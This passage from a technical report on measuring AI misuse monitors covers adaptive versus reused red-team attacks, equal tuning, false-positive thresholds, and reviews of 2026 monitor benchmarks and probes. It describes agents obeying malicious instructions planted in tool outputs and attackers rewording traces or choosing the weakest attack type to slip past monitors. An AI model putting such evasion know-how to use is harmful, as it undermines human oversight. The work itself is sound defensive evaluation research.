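adaptive gain = minₐ *D*(*L*, *a*) − *D*(*S*, *a*₀).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

*D*(*L*, *a*₀) − minₐ *D*(*L*, *a*) ≥ 0,

because *L* can't do worse on *a*₀ than on its own worst type. The reused gain is therefore never smaller than the adaptive gain, and the two are equal only when *a*₀ is also a worst case for *L*. An invented example with two attack types shows how far apart they can be.

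| Attacks in the test | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
| Type Y | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Each monitor's worst type | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Equal mix of X and Y | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The short monitor is weakest on type Y, and reusing type Y attacks on the long monitor shows a gain of 35 points. But the long monitor is weakest on type X, so the gain is 15 points when each monitor is tested on its weakest type. With twenty attacks a day, a developer who trusted the reused attacks would expect the long monitor to raise the number caught from 6 to 13. Once the attackers switched to type X, it would catch 9.

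By the same argument, attacks chosen against the long monitor and reused on the short one can't overstate the adaptive gain, and here they show a loss of 25 points. A reader who knows which monitor a frozen attack set targeted therefore knows whether the published gain is an upper or a lower bound. If the set targeted neither monitor, the published gain can be too high or too low. The equal mix shows a gain of only 5 points.

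Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend finding the most effective attack for each test example rather than using the single attack that works best on average. For a monitor, this means measuring its result against the most effective attack on each harmful task, then averaging those results across tasks. The inequality holds for every task, so it also holds for the average.

The closest evidence that this happens in practice comes from language-understanding tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four question sets with each of 18 models, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representations. Filtering with stronger models left harder questions. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45%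 on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model.

Filtering questions with a model's own base model usually lowered that model several places in the ranking and never raised it. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in questions that people had written to fool a particular model. That model scored well below chance on them, while most others scored at about chance. These were older models scored on accuracy, so the results support the direction of the effect but don't show how large it would be for monitors.

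### When the search misses the worst attack

Testers rarely know whether they have found the worst attack. Let *e*ₛ be the number of points by which the lowest TPR they find for the short monitor exceeds its true minimum, and *e*ₗ the same for the long monitor. Then

measured gain = adaptive gain + *e*ₗ − *e*ₛ.

Neither error can be negative, so a weak search makes each monitor look better than it is. It overstates the gain only if the error is larger for the long monitor. Suppose the testers find type Y for the short monitor but find nothing that the long one catches less than 60% of the time. They report a gain of 30 points when the true figure is 15. This mistake is likely when the short monitor has been in use for a year and testers already know its weaknesses. If the search is so weak that both monitors catch 98% of everything it finds, the measured gain disappears.

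An imperfect search can also break the inequality, because the attacks found for the long monitor might be less effective than the ones the testers could have reused. Testers can prevent this by trying every attack they find on both monitors and taking each monitor's lowest TPR over the combined pool. The proof then applies to that pool. Phang and colleagues similarly suggest filtering questions with several different models so that the set doesn't single out one of them.

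Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* estimates that elicitation techniques improve performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In the previous section's example, extra inference compute was worth 6.3 times the training compute at a 1% FPR. A difference in how well testers prepared their attacks could therefore plausibly be as large as the effect they were trying to measure, though AISI's range describes general performance and not skill at attacking monitors.

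*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected results much more than model version did. The paper concludes that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. A TPR without a description of the red team has the same limitation. Using the same set-up for every model doesn't solve the problem, because comparable conditions don't guarantee full elicitation, as McFadyen and colleagues note in their study of token budgets.

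Choosing the worst attack type also introduces the same kind of bias as picking the best of many compute settings. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of each of ten attack types, and the test has 50 attacks of each type. By chance, the lowest measured TPR will be about 49%. Testing an equally good second monitor on that type would show an apparent gain of about 11 points, or less if both monitors tend to miss the same attacks.

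*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this bias in prompt selection. In experiments with eleven open models, correcting for the bias could change whether a tuned prompt looked better than the default. The remedy for a red team is again fresh data, meaning new attacks of the type that looked worst.

### What equal effort requires

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend that any security test state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A comparison of two monitors should assume the same attacker for both and give the testers the same budget against each.

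It is fairer to set that budget in attempts and working hours than in money. If the short monitor costs half a cent per trace and the long one costs 5 cents, $1,000 buys 200,000 attempts against the short monitor but only 20,000 against the long one. The long monitor would be tested less thoroughly, which would make the gain look larger, even though a real attacker doesn't pay to run the monitor. Testers also learn as they go, so half should start with the short monitor and half with the long one.

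Equal knowledge is harder to define. A monitor that reasons at length produces text that could show testers how it reached its verdict, while one that answers immediately produces almost none. If testers can read this text, they know more about the monitor that reasons at length. The developer should decide before testing whether a real attacker could see the text, and report that decision.

The TPR should count only attacks that achieve their aim. Suppose that testers facing the long monitor produce 100 traces, of which 80 do harm, and the monitor flags 36 of the harmful traces and none of the harmless ones. Its TPR is then 36 out of 80, or 45%. Counting the harmless traces as missed attacks would lower it to 36%, and the gain over the short monitor's 30% would shrink from 15 points to 6. Phang and colleagues found a similar problem in their filtered questions, which included more cases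 where human annotators had disagreed about the answer, because selecting the examples a model gets wrong also selects mislabeled ones.

Failed attacks are still informative, because testers may have given up some of the harm to avoid a stronger monitor. If all 100 traces aimed at the short monitor did harm and it caught 30, then 70% of attempts did harm undetected. Against the long monitor, only 44% did. Reporting this share alongside the TPR accounts for attacks that the monitor made less effective.

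Testers often use a language model to judge which attacks succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. They also warn that a defence that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. If the judge and the monitor are the same model, both may overlook the same harm, and the test then leaves out the missed attack. Where possible, checking the outcome directly, such as whether a file was deleted, avoids this problem.

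Even with equal budgets, the search may have stopped too early. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps and checking that attacks don't become more successful. The next table applies this check to the example, with invented results for the lowest TPR found so far.

| Attempts against each monitor | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
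| 100 | 45% | 75% | 30 points |
| 200 | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| 400 | 31% | 55% | 24 points |
| 800 | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| 1,600 | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

A developer who stopped at 200 attempts would have red-teamed both monitors equally and still reported twice the true gain. The short monitor's TPR levels off after about 400 attempts, while the long monitor's is still falling at 800. Publishing the whole table also helps readers interpret the result, since a TPR of 55% means little unless they know it took 400 attempts to bring it that low.

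A flat curve can also mean that the testers ran out of ideas. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying the search on a deliberately broken system. If testers can't find the known flaw in a weakened monitor, their failure to find flaws in the real one is poor evidence that it has none. They also advise using distinct attacks, because near-copies add little. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a flat curve from an automated search alone isn't enough to rule out stronger attacks.

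### A baseline monitor with less tuning

A developer can also exaggerate the gain by tuning only the long monitor. Suppose the developer spends a week improving the long monitor's prompt but uses a first draft for the short monitor's. If the same work would have raised the short monitor's worst-case TPR from 30% to 40%, only 5 points of the 15-point gain come from longer reasoning. A developer who also reused the attacks would report a gain of 35 points.

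Poorly tuned baselines have overstated gains in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Several papers claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that changing a single setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the new optimizers were only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

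Claims about reasoning have had the same problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than standard evaluations did. In several cases, the original model did better than the trained one when given a suitable prompt and sampling settings.

Giving both monitors the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair. A prompt that asks for a careful step-by-step analysis may suit the long monitor and confuse the short one. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with optimizers. Even similar optimizers can need very different settings, and the best value of one setting was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends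 holding prompts constant when comparing how prompts work, but notes that evaluators may need to adapt them to each model when measuring what it can do. It recommends scoring the outputs the same way in both cases.

Equal tuning therefore means that the developer tries the same number of prompts for each monitor, on the same tuning traces, and keeps the best one for each. Setting both thresholds at the same FPR prevents one kind of unequal tuning, but the developer can still tune the prompt, the scoring scale and the way of combining runs more for one monitor than for the other. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), another optimizer comparison, recommends equal tuning opportunities and a fixed test evaluation.

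The International Network calls tuning on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests looking first at a handful of items, then using 70–80% of the others for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For a developer with 200 attacks, that would leave about 50 for the final test and an uncertainty of about ±14 points. The Network treats these shares as a rule of thumb and says absolute numbers matter more, so a developer with few attacks would do better to create new ones for the final test. It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they rejected.

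Red-teaming can make the tuning unequal again. If the developer fixes the long monitor's prompt after each round of attacks, the short monitor's prompt needs the same number of fixes. The testers then have to search for attacks again, because the ones they found were worst cases for the earlier versions of the monitors.

### Reproducibility, cost and attackers who know less

Two laboratories can run the same frozen set of attacks years apart, whereas two adaptive red teams will never search in quite the same way. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test defences against hidden behaviour planted in models, acknowledges that reusing well-known attacks makes studies easier to compare. But it finds such tests narrow and arguably outdated, and recommends more varied attacks over more attacks. Results from frozen sets are also less reproducible than they seem because, as Rando and colleagues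 note, providers update their models without announcing it.

A developer can get most of both advantages by freezing the attacks after the adaptive test. If the developer shares the pool of attacks from all the searches and a record of the search effort, another laboratory can recompute each monitor's lowest TPR. The pool will favour any later monitor because nobody searched for attacks against that monitor, so a new monitor needs a new search.

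The objection about cost is stronger. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls adaptive attacks crucial but says many researchers will likely lack the resources for them, and it argues for shared test frameworks. In the prompt-injection study, the researchers ran adaptive attacks on only 40 cases because a full run would have been too expensive. With 40 cases, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Testing a ladder of three monitors plus one with extra compute would require four separate searches for attacks.

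The developer can use the inequality to avoid some of this work. If attacks chosen against the short monitor show a gain of only 3 points, a thorough search against the long one can't increase that gain by more than *e*ₛ, the error in the first search. The developer can then drop that long monitor and red-team settings with larger gains instead. Releasing the monitor's code and prompt also saves outside testers time. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues mention an analysis of published defences in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

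A real attacker may also know less than the testers, but the usual reply is that secrecy is a fragile defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A monitor's weaknesses don't reliably meet either condition. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testing with "bounding adversaries", which stand in for real attackers and set a limit on how dangerous they could be. If knowledgeable testers can't push the TPR below 45%, a less informed attacker probably won't either.

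That reply works for each monitor's TPR but not for the difference between two TPRs. In the example, attackers who know nothing about either monitor and use both types equally produce a gain of 5 points, less than the 15 points that fully informed testers measure. The gain is 35 points if attackers learned to use type Y against the old monitor and don't know that the developer has replaced it. The developer therefore needs to run tests with attackers who know different amounts about the monitors.

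Choosing those levels takes judgement. AISI uses elicitation to represent actors with different skills, knowledge and resources. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the effort of a motivated bad actor, but leaves open how much elicitation is enough. For a monitor upgrade, the developer could test attackers who know only the old monitor and attackers who know the new one. If attackers need a month to notice the change, the gain is 35 points for that month and 15 points afterwards.

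## How recent monitor studies report their comparisons

A thorough test of extra compute needs a low false positive rate, thousands of benign cases, a comparison monitor with the same compute budget, and a new search for attacks against each monitor. Three studies from 2026 each met some of these requirements.

### A benchmark scored at a 10% false-positive rate

The misuse-monitoring benchmark that Pramod and colleagues released in October 2026 contains about 6,200 agent traces. In 1,164 of them, the agent carries out innocent-looking requests that a user has split from a harmful goal, and 583 harmless traces serve as a comparison. Another 2,828 contain a malicious instruction in a tool's output, and the agent obeys it in 1,881 of these and ignores it in 947. In the remaining 1,644, the agent refuses partway through a harmful task.

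The benchmark tests 17 monitor configurations, which differ in how much of the trace they read and in what they judge. The table shows four of them, all using the model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. TPRs are measured at an FPR of at most 10%. A first flag is "in time" if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the agent completes the harmful goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split goals: AUROC | TPR | First flag in time | Tool instructions: AUROC | TPR | First flag in time |
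|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history; the overall intention | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | – |
| Whole history; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the history; the agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The second and third monitors receive the same history, but one judges the agent's overall intention and the other judges its latest action. Every trace in the tool-instruction set contains a malicious instruction, including the benign traces, where the agent ignores it. The intention monitor does little better than chance on this set because it reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent obeys it, while the action monitor can detect whether the agent obeyed.

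The better question also takes less compute, because the monitor gives a score only after the agent's messages rather than after every message. A simpler prompt from the same benchmark allows a direct comparison between changing the question and adding reasoning. On tool instructions, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this prompt's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.59, while showing the monitor the agent's messages and asking about the latest action raised it to 0.85. A developer who tested extra reasoning with only the simpler prompt would have missed the larger improvement, which also takes less compute.

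### Why a high AUROC can hide badly timed flags

In one of the benchmark's traces, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes the theft of financial data at message 68. A flag raised anywhere from message 25 to message 68 is on time. A flag at message 14 is early, and one at message 71 is late.

Neither AUROC nor TPR measures these differences, because each trace's score is the highest score the monitor gives to any of its messages. A monitor that flags every attack trace at its first message could have a perfect AUROC as long as it flags no benign traces.

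Late flags were rare. On split goals, the monitor that judges overall intention often flagged one message too early, because it also scores the user's messages and the window opens only with the agent's reply. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its timing result rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judges the latest action.

They also examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the labelled harm. Eighteen marked preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, which does not count as harm under the labelling rules. Two marked steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one flag was unjustified. Many developers would want a phishing draft flagged, so a poor timing result doesn't always mean that the monitor misread the trace.

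The choice of threshold matters even more. For the table, Pramod and colleagues picked each monitor's best threshold on the test traces, separately for TPR and for timing, so the 94% and 43% in one row may require different thresholds. When they set a single threshold on other benign traces and repeated this over 500 random splits, the timing result for judging the latest action fell from 43% to 26%. The monitor that reads only the current message stayed at 33%, moving ahead of a monitor that rereads the whole history at every step.

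### What extra reasoning did in the benchmark

Pramod and colleagues ran four monitor prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning on the split-goal traces. Reasoning made Gemma's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised its AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036. It made Qwen3.6 27B's output 38 to 113 times as long and lowered its AUROC by 0.004 to 0.024.

Reasoning barely changed the TPRs at a 10% FPR. With Gemma, two prompts had a usable threshold, and reasoning raised their TPRs by half a percentage point or less. Timing improved much more for these two prompts, from 14% to 26% and from 6% to 24%, although these figures again use thresholds picked on the test traces. With Qwen, reasoning made timing worse for every prompt with a usable threshold. These results don't show what happens at a 1% FPR, where Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning usually lowered the TPR.

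These results do not compare the reasoning monitors with a larger model or repeated runs given the same compute budget. The multipliers also cover only the text the monitor wrote, so total compute may have grown far less than a hundredfold.

With Qwen's built-in reasoning switched on, the model used up its output limit before it wrote a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. One prompt's AUROC was 0.50 with reasoning on and 0.97 with it off. A developer who looked only at AUROC might have wrongly concluded that the extra compute spent on reasoning ruins the monitor. The fault was visible in the number of different scores, which fell from 303 to 10. Pramod and colleagues recommend reporting that number next to AUROC.

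### When a 10% false-positive rate makes sense

A 10% false positive rate (FPR) suits this benchmark for two reasons. First, most of the monitors could meet it. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type with Gemma had no usable threshold. Second, the benchmark has only 525 benign traces for split goals, so a 10% FPR allows 52 false alarms, while a 0.1% FPR allows none.

A review team could not handle a 10% FPR. In the running example of 20,000 traces a day, it would give reviewers about 2,000 benign traces to read in full, but a team with time to review 1,000 single actions can read only about 20 traces of 50 steps. The benchmark's results are more useful for choosing the first stage of a cascade.

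A TPR reported at an FPR of "at most 10%" may have been measured at a much lower FPR. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each decision a single whole-number score. On split goals, a threshold of 9 had an FPR of about 14%, so Pramod and colleagues had to use a threshold of 10, which flagged no benign traces. Haiku caught 55% of attacks at that threshold. This TPR, measured at an FPR of 0%, appears in the same column as other models' TPRs at FPRs of up to 10%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught at least 96% of attacks with the same two prompts, although the two models' AUROCs differed by only about 0.02.

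The FPR would also change if the benign traffic included refusals. At thresholds set for a 10% FPR on ordinary benign traces, most of the monitors that judge the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Some organisations would want to review those traces and others would count them as false alarms, so a published FPR should come with a definition of "benign".

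### Counting operations for text monitors and probes

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared two text-reading monitors with four probes at recognising harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows both text monitors and two of the probes, at thresholds intended to give a 1% FPR.

| Monitor | AUROC | TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |
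| Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Probe, highest rolling average | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Probe, average over the whole text | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |

Guan and colleagues report the measured FPR beside every TPR. The fine-tuned model and the rolling probe have the same TPR, but on 483 safe answers the probe raised about 33 false alarms and the fine-tuned model raised one. If the paper had listed only "TPR at 1% FPR", the two would have looked equally good.

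The measured FPRs missed their target because the thresholds came from only 51 safe answers. If a threshold is set at the highest of 51 scores from safe answers, the Beta formula from earlier gives a 95% range of 0.05% to 7.0% for the true FPR. All six monitors' measured rates, from 0.2% to 6.8%, fall inside that range, so the comparison can't rank the monitors at a 1% FPR. Using most of the safe answers for calibration wouldn't have solved this, because the whole study had only 534.

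Guan and colleagues measure compute as marginal operations, meaning those that each monitor adds to the work of generating the answer. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many as the rolling probe. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. A 4-billion-parameter model uses about 8 billion operations per token, while a linear probe on the monitored model's 5,120 activations per token uses about 10,000.

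The probe has this advantage only when it has access to the activations while the model generates its answer, as with Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini. Otherwise someone must run the answer through the 32-billion-parameter model in a separate pass, which takes up to eight times as many operations as running Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues did this when they used the rolling probe to block harmful answers from smaller models. The same probe can therefore need by far the least compute of any monitor in the table, or the most.

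The operation counts strongly support running a probe on every answer from a model that the developer hosts. They don't show how best to use a larger compute budget, because no two monitors used the same amount of compute. The two text monitors were the closest in compute, and the larger one's extra operations brought no improvement. When the monitors scored answers as the model wrote them, the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, caught 57.5% of harmful answers at a 16.3% FPR, while Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% at 5.8%. Differences in training may explain that gap better than size does.

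Guan and colleagues also measured how early each monitor raised its first flag. The median was 3% of the way through the answer for Qwen3Guard and 14% for the rolling probe. The study has no labels for where the harm begins, so Qwen3Guard's earlier flag might be a quick detection or a reaction to the user's prompt. The misuse benchmark's window would help distinguish these.

### A control at matched test-time cost

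*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a cascade for diffusion language models, which draft a whole answer at once and refine it over many steps. At each step, a small linear probe scores the model's activations to detect whether the user's prompt is harmful. If many of these scores are close to the boundary between safe and harmful, the cascade passes the case to a larger probe.

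Unlike with an ordinary probe, Liu and colleagues train the cascade's larger probe only on doubtful cases and use it only on those cases. They tested these two changes separately. The table gives their results for one model on two sets of prompts, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. "Average parameters" is the number of monitor parameters used per prompt.

| Larger probe trained on | Larger probe used on | WildGuardMix: average parameters | F1 | ToxicChat: average parameters | F1 |
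|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | All cases | 1.05 million | 87.8 | 1.05 million | 87.1 |
| All cases | Doubtful cases | 0.26 million | 88.5 | 0.16 million | 88.3 |
| Doubtful cases | All cases | 1.05 million | 89.3 | 1.05 million | 87.7 |
| Doubtful cases | Doubtful cases | 0.26 million | 89.5 | 0.16 million | 90.3 |

The second and fourth rows are the matched comparison. In both, a probe of the same size receives exactly the same prompts, so only the training data differ. Training on doubtful cases adds 1 point on WildGuardMix and 2 on ToxicChat. Comparing the first row with the last would show gains of 1.7 and 3.2 points, but not how much came from each change.

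In their matched comparison, Liu and colleagues didn't test the cascade against a single smaller probe. Their larger probe has 256 hidden units, and a version with 64 would have about 0.26 million parameters. It could score every WildGuardMix prompt using the same number of parameters as the cascade uses on average. Without that test, their results don't show that a cascade is the best use of that many parameters.

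They report compute in three units, which can rank the same monitors differently. On the largest of their four models, the cascade used about a ninth as many parameters as an ordinary probe that reads only the last step. It also used 17% fewer operations, but took about 60% longer to finish once the answer was complete. The parameter count is low partly because it includes the linear probe only once, although that probe runs at every step. All the times are under a millisecond, so the delay hardly matters here, but a similar mismatch between language-model monitors could mean minutes of waiting.

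The main results are accuracy and F1, neither measured at a fixed FPR. The appendix gives both error rates, which are better evidence. For the model in the table, the cascade caught 84.9% of harmful WildGuardMix prompts at a 6.4% FPR. All eight simpler probes caught fewer and raised more false alarms. The cascade is therefore better near a 6% FPR, but it might not be at 0.1%, because ROC curves can cross, as those of monitors A and B do.

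Liu and colleagues also compared the cascade with Llama-Guard-3-1B, a language-model classifier with over 2,000 times as many parameters as the cascade uses on average. After training on WildGuardMix, the classifier had an F1 of 89.9 on that set, about the same as the cascade's 89.5. On ToxicChat, which neither was trained on, the classifier scored 80.4 and the cascade scored 73.2. Testing on WildGuardMix alone would therefore have shown almost no benefit from the extra compute.

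### The three designs side by side

| Study | FPR | Benign test cases | Compute unit | Rival at equal compute | Attacks adapted to each monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | At most 10% per trace | 525 for split goals, 853 for tool instructions | Tokens written per trace | None | No, apart from a small trial with two monitors |
| Guan and colleagues | Aimed at 1%, measured at 0.2% to 6.8% | 483 | Added operations | None | No |
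| Liu and colleagues | Not fixed; 6.2% to 8.3% for the cascades on WildGuardMix | About 970 on WildGuardMix | Average parameters, operations and milliseconds | The same cascade with different training data | No |

All three main tests use frozen attacks that weren't designed against any particular monitor, so the measured differences could be too large or too small. In a small trial, Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword traces that a monitor had flagged, without changing what the agent did. At the same score threshold, 7 of 80 reworded traces got past the monitor that judges overall intention, and 2 of 80 got past the one that judges the latest action. This is weak evidence about which monitor is harder to fool, because the two can have different false positive rates at the same threshold and a real attacker could also change the actions.

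Two other 2026 studies that Pramod and colleagues cite are closer to what a compute comparison needs. *SLEIGHT-Bench*, by Najt and colleagues, ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of 40 attacks at a 1% FPR, and the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs. Flagging every case that any run flagged would therefore have caught at most half of the attacks. Koran and colleagues compared three different monitors with three copies of one monitor, and the varied group gained 2.4 times as much. This comparison is fair if the monitors use similar amounts of compute.

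### What a complete report states

A report on whether extra compute improves a monitor should give:

- what the monitor scores (actions or whole traces), the FPR chosen in advance, and the FPR measured on new benign cases;
- the number and source of the benign cases and attacks, and how many separate tasks they come from;
- each monitor's TPR at the chosen FPR and at FPRs ten times lower and higher, with the attacks newly caught and newly missed;
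- average compute per benign case, including the text read, and the result of the best rival at the same compute;
- the number of prompts and settings tried for each monitor;
- the share of outputs without a valid score, and the share of benign cases tied at the top score;
- the effort spent searching for attacks against each monitor, and the lowest TPR found.

With invented numbers, such a report could fit into one paragraph:

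Monitor M scores single actions by coding agents. Its developer compared versions with short and long reasoning at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, chosen before testing to match 1,000 reviews for 1,000,000 actions a day. The developer set each version's threshold using 50,000 benign actions. On another 50,000 from a later week, the FPR was 0.10% with short reasoning and 0.11% with long reasoning. On the same 400 attacks from 80 tasks, long reasoning raised the true positive rate (TPR) from 50% to 58%, catching 44 attacks that short reasoning missed and missing 12 that it caught. Resampling whole tasks and resetting the thresholds gave a 95% interval of 3 to 13 points for the gain. The TPR rose from 31% to 33% at a 0.01% FPR and from 66% to 71% at a 1% FPR. Including reading the input, short reasoning takes 1 × 10¹⁴ operations per benign action and long reasoning takes 4 × 10¹⁴. The next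 larger model in the family also takes 4 × 10¹⁴ when it answers immediately, and it caught 57% of the attacks, so the test does not show which is the better use of compute. The developer tried 12 prompts for each of the three monitors on separate traces. Every output contained a valid score, and 0.02% of benign actions tied for the highest score. Testers also made 800 attempts against each version of M to find the type of attack it caught least often. On new attacks of that type, the TPR was 34% with short reasoning and 41% with long reasoning. The TPR with long reasoning was still falling when the attempts ran out, so the true gain against adaptive attackers may be smaller than 7 points.
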